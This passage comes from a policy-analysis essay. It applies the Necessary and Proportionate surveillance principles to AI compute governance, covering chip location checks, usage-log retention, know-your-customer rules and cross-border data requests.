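If a state breaks these rules, the thirteenth principle requires penalties, redress for the people affected and the exclusion of evidence. Money would seldom help A, who loses nothing measurable when an official reads a list of login times. The applicants in *Ekimdzhiev* similarly argued that people can hardly prove distress over something they didn't know about, and suggested a lump sum. A would probably care more about getting the records destroyed, which Bulgarian courts had no power to order. B could more easily prove a loss, for example if its compute totals leaked to a competitor.

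Under the exclusion rule, if the AI Office took B's job logs without a judge's approval, it couldn't use them, or any evidence they led to, to fine B. The rule covers "any proceeding", so it might also stop the office from relying on the logs to get a dangerous model withdrawn from sale. EFF and ARTICLE 19 acknowledge that some legal systems always exclude illegally obtained evidence, while others weigh the illegality against other factors. Weighing makes more sense when the proceeding is meant to protect the public rather than punish B.

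The state must destroy even lawfully obtained records, or return them to those affected, once they have served their purpose. Returning a copy of an invoice achieves little if officials keep another. If a regulator trained an AI classifier on A's chip readings and then deleted the readings, it would still have a tool made from them. The principle excludes derived evidence from legal proceedings but doesn't clearly require the state to destroy derived tools.

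The thirteenth principle also calls for protecting whistleblowers. This protection is meant for people who reveal illegal surveillance, such as a cloud company's employee who reports that a ministry gets customers' login records without a judge's approval. Necessary and Proportionate cites a UN expert who wanted states to protect such people from legal reprisals and workplace discipline. The employee at B who disclosed an unreported training run exposed a company's conduct rather than a state's, and would need protection under other laws.

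## May a state require record-keeping, customer identification or location reporting?

The rules on judicial approval, notice and published figures govern a state's access to existing records. Governments also want laws that would make companies create records by logging usage, identifying customers or helping to locate chips. The eleventh principle, on the integrity of communications and systems, bans most such laws, even with a judge's approval. Read literally, it rules out compulsory usage logs and know-your-customer rules even for the largest customers, although the reasons behind it apply much better to a student renting eight chips than to a company renting 10,000. Location checks on data-centre chips are easier to defend, especially if the operator may choose a physical audit instead.

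The May 2014 text from Necessary and Proportionate contains three prohibitions and puts the one on record-keeping in two different ways:

| What a state may not compel | Whom it may not compel | Compute measure |
|---|---|---|
| Building surveillance or monitoring capability into systems | Service providers, hardware vendors, software vendors | Location checks on chips |
| Collecting or keeping particular information "purely" for Communications Surveillance | The same three groups | Records of who has which chips |
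| Collecting or keeping data "a priori", meaning before there is any suspicion | Service providers | Usage logs at cloud companies |
| Identifying users | Not specified | Know-your-customer rules |

In the legal analysis from Necessary and Proportionate, EFF and ARTICLE 19 argue that people have a right to build communication systems that outsiders can't get into. They were writing after reports that American and British agencies had obtained companies' encryption keys, installed backdoors and undermined cryptographic standards used by millions. Weakening security for one purpose almost always weakens it for others, because criminals can use a weakness that a government creates for itself.

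EFF and ARTICLE 19 also argue that retaining all customer data is disproportionate, because it treats everybody's communications as potentially criminal. They compare it to a government unreasonably making everyone leave the front door unlocked in case the police need to search one house, or install cameras at home in case a prosecutor later wants the film.

### Location checks and the Clipper Chip

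Opponents of built-in chip controls often cite the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them using stored copies of the keys, an arrangement called "key escrow". NVIDIA's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* notes that researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

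NVIDIA mainly objected to kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely. Its chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a hacker who took over a kill switch could do a lot of damage. That is a good argument against kill switches, but it doesn't apply to location checks, which don't turn anything off.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with Clipper for three reasons. A location ping needs only a software update, it can't read what a chip is computing, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms. The first reason doesn't help under the eleventh principle, which also covers software vendors. The second is the most important difference, because Clipper existed to give the government access to private messages. Openness is also an improvement, though a state can still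 compel a company to build something openly.

CAIS Action Fund overstates its case in two places. It says that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, but under the wording it quotes, the bill merely does not require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. That wording might not cover a backdoor that copied data without slowing the chip. CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors, but it leaves out "optional", the first word of NVIDIA's sentence. The omission matters because the dispute is about a legal mandate.

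Location checks raise security concerns. Hoefer warns that chips with beacons or "call home" features could become targets for attack, and that someone could disable simple pings or route them through proxies. CAIS Action Fund replies that modern AI chips can already prove their configuration to a remote server, and that prototypes of the location check run on H100s. If so, the ping adds little for a hacker to exploit. A central record of every exported chip's location would be a more attractive target, even if the chips themselves were secure.

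The bill would also accept on-site audits and company attestations, so it wouldn't strictly force a chip maker to build anything unless the Commerce Department stopped accepting those alternatives. But EFF and ARTICLE 19 cite the rule that a state may not investigate crimes on another state's territory without its consent, so American officials auditing a Malaysian data centre for smuggled chips would need Malaysia's permission.

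### Does the ban cover information that isn't protected?

The locations of chips in large data centres are probably not Protected Information, but a state may still be barred from compelling companies to build location checks. The ban on monitoring capability doesn't mention Protected Information, and its stated aims are the "integrity, security and privacy" of communications systems. A backdoor damages a system's integrity and security as soon as a company installs it, even if no official ever collects a record.

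However, Necessary and Proportionate introduces all thirteen principles by saying that they govern surveillance "with regard to Protected Information". The term "monitoring capability" also needs some limit, because without one a law requiring temperature sensors in data centres would breach the Principles.

The ban's stated aims suggest that it should apply when a required feature could monitor people's communications or makes the system less secure, whether or not the data it first collects is protected information. A state could probably require chips in a commercial data centre to answer a ping that reports only a distance, through a channel the chip already has. It could not require this of a hobbyist's workstation at home, because there the ping can reveal where a person is. A required program that streamed utilisation readings would be much harder to defend, because somebody could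 later link the readings to a customer.

Whether the ban on record-keeping applies depends more on the kind of information. The ban covers only what companies keep for Communications Surveillance. A law requiring NVIDIA to record which company bought each chip would probably fall outside it, but one requiring a list of the people who log in to those chips would be covered.

### From opt-in to compulsory

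NVIDIA already has software that can do some of this. In December 2025, it described its fleet-monitoring service as opt-in, with customers installing it and managing what it collects. The service can read data but can't change how a chip works, and NVIDIA planned to publish the source code so that outsiders could check it. NVIDIA also said that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, but the service can still detect where they are, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out.

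Since NVIDIA's November 2026 announcement, neoclouds outside the United States have had to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which was previously optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company's stated reason is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The requirement probably doesn't breach the eleventh principle, which restricts what states compel rather than what a supplier asks of its customers. However, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA made the announcement before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress. Lawmakers were then deciding whether to require location checks by law. If a government gets a company to adopt monitoring by threatening legislation, the effect is much the same as a mandate, but without the public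 law that the first principle demands.

The software also collects more than a location check needs. The NVIDIA description lists power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the links between chips, which classifiers use to recognise training. A law that required this software just to stop smuggling would also fail the necessity principle, because a ping or an audit would reveal less.

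### Records that providers keep anyway

A cloud company keeps invoices to get paid, so it doesn't keep them "purely" for surveillance. A law that makes it keep records longer than it otherwise would is a harder case. Suppose a provider records one reading of each metric per chip per minute and deletes each reading after 30 days, and a new law requires it to keep them for two years. Customer B's run of 10,000 chips for 90 days produces about 1.3 billion readings of each metric. The provider has its own reasons to keep each reading for the first month. If it has no use for them after that, it keeps them for the other 23 months purely because the state might want them, and the law breaches the ban.

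The next sentence of the principle, "A priori data retention or collection should never be required of service providers," omits the word "purely" and so seems to remove the exception for records with a business use. But it names only service providers, while the sentence before it also covers hardware and software vendors. The exception therefore still applies to a chip maker like NVIDIA, even if the flat ban overrides it for a cloud company. This reading is probably better than treating the second sentence as a more forceful repetition of the first, and it makes a duty to keep chip sales records easier to justify than a duty to keep cloud usage logs.

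Read literally, the flat ban would also rule out ordinary tax laws that require every business to keep its invoices for years. The drafters can hardly have intended that. EFF and ARTICLE 19 were objecting to the retention of customer data to help investigations, so a general bookkeeping law is a reasonable exception. A law specifically for AI compute would not be a reasonable exception, even if those records were also useful for billing.

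Under the ban, a regulator can still ask a judge to order a provider to preserve B's readings once there is evidence against B, because that order is not "a priori". It can use invoices that the provider kept for its own reasons, if doing so meets the other principles. It can also require B to document its own training run, since B is acting as the provider's customer and not as a service provider. But B is a service provider to its chatbot users, so requiring it to keep their conversations would breach the ban.

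### Must customers say who they are?

The ban on compelled identification in Necessary and Proportionate is best read as covering general duties to identify customers, not individual court orders. The 2013 version said states should not compel the identification of users "as a precondition for service provision". The 2014 version omits that phrase, so read literally, it stops a judge from ordering a provider to name a suspect. That makes little sense, because the same text lets judges approve access to the identities of people who communicate. The legal analysis published the same month as the 2014 version still uses the older phrase.

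Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would have to identify only customers whose usage passed a high threshold. A customer could start anonymously and give a name months later, so a government could argue that identification was never a precondition for service. The omission in the 2014 text rules out that argument.

The drafters based this ban on the right of individuals to express themselves anonymously. Customer A might want to train a model that mocks the government and publish it anonymously. A's usual provider has A's card details, but A could look for a provider that asks for less. An identification rule covering every customer would remove that option. The 2024 American proposal came close to such a rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that everyone would in effect need "a license to use the Internet", and that people might give up proxy services that protect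 them online. The Coalition cited the findings of a presidential committee, which had also warned of friction with allies whose help the United States needs against cyber threats.

B could hardly expect to stay anonymous, because its run costs about $43 million at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, and few providers would supply that much computing without knowing who was paying. B is also not an individual with a right to anonymous expression. A rule requiring customers using more than 10^25 operations to give a registered company name would breach the wording of the Principles, which protects "users" of every kind, but it would do almost no harm to the right to anonymous expression that the wording is meant to protect.

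Such a rule might not be very effective, though. A smuggler can set up a company with an innocent name, which is why know-your-customer proposals include identifying owners. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on customers and the people who control them. They also note that AI can already produce convincing fake identity documents. Checks that are better at stopping determined evasion have to collect more information about individuals, which makes it harder for a government to defend them as rules about companies.

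### The case for selective record-keeping

Compute-governance researchers make the strong counterargument that the drafters were worried about mass surveillance, which isn't needed to regulate large AI models. Heim and colleagues would focus on the few companies able to build the most advanced systems. Providers could keep the detailed records themselves unless an investigation or court case required them, and governments could often use anonymous totals instead. This would be like requiring a few chemical plants to log what they make.

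The comparison is fair for invoices and chip totals, and it shows that "never" is too broad. A duty to keep the chip totals of 30 large companies for two years would breach the text while causing very little of the harm that EFF and ARTICLE 19 describe.

It is less clear that the duty would stay narrow. Heim and colleagues say that records of usage below the threshold could also be useful, for example to spot customers who split their work among providers or worrying trends in particular regions. Looking for either means keeping records about people who have done nothing unusual. Heim and colleagues also cite telephone and internet data retention laws as precedents, and these are the kind of law that the Principles' drafters most wanted to stop.

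The best case for advance retention is tracing harm after it happens. Suppose an unknown developer's model attacks a hospital network 14 months after training. Investigators don't know whose records they need until then, so they couldn't have obtained a preservation order in time. But the provider's invoices would probably still exist, and would show which customers rented enough chips to train such a model. Only the minute-by-minute readings would be gone. Those could help distinguish one large run from many small ones, but that seems a modest gain for keeping billions of readings about customers who had no part in the attack.

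Physical audits avoid most of these problems, because an inspector can count chips without anyone building a monitoring system or storing logs. Heim and colleagues suggest that direct inspections may be necessary for AI companies that run their own data centres, because there is no separate compute provider to contradict a false report. But an audit only shows what hardware a company has at the time of the inspection, so it can't establish what the company computed earlier.

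### When the records are in another country

The twelfth principle deals with requests that cross borders. Suppose A, a student in Finland, rents eight chips in a Finnish data centre owned by an American cloud company. Investigators in the United States want A's name, login times and chip readings.

US authorities could order an American company to produce compute usage records stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after US agencies had run into limits on getting data that American providers stored in other countries, as Heim and colleagues explain. Four years earlier, EFF and ARTICLE 19 had condemned this kind of "pulling" in their legal analysis of the Necessary and Proportionate principles. They consider it a breach of international law when the country where the data is stored hasn't agreed, and think investigators should use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which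 one government asks another to obtain evidence.

Under the twelfth principle, whichever agreement applies should adopt the law that protects individuals better. The Stored Communications Act requires only a subpoena for A's name and login times. If Finnish law required a judge's approval for the login times, American authorities would need a judge's approval too. The two laws have to be compared for each record, since American law might be stricter about the chip readings. B would benefit less because the rule protects individuals. It would cover the engineers in B's job logs but not necessarily B's chip totals.

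Requests for law enforcement must also satisfy "dual criminality", which requires the suspected act to be a crime in both countries. If the United States suspects A of hacking a bank, the request easily meets this test. If it suspects A's provider of renting chips to a Chinese company without the licence that the November 2026 rule requires, Finland should refuse unless it has a similar offence. The European AI Office would face the same problem if it asked the United States for help over B's unreported model, because the American reporting rule no longer exists.

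Finally, the twelfth principle forbids states from using foreign requests to get around their own laws. The Stored Communications Act doesn't stop a cloud company from volunteering customer records to foreign agencies, so an American regulator with no right to A's chip readings could ask a European ministry to collect them and pass them on. The principle forbids the regulator from making that request, whether or not European privacy law would stop the ministry from complying.

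Heim and colleagues propose a compromise for American reporting rules in which a provider would report a European customer to that customer's own government, which would then share some information with the US government. Reporting to the customer's government fits the twelfth principle well, because that country's law would govern the report. Sharing the information could become a way around legal limits, which the principle prohibits, unless the agreement is public and allows each government to pass on only what the other could lawfully have collected itself.
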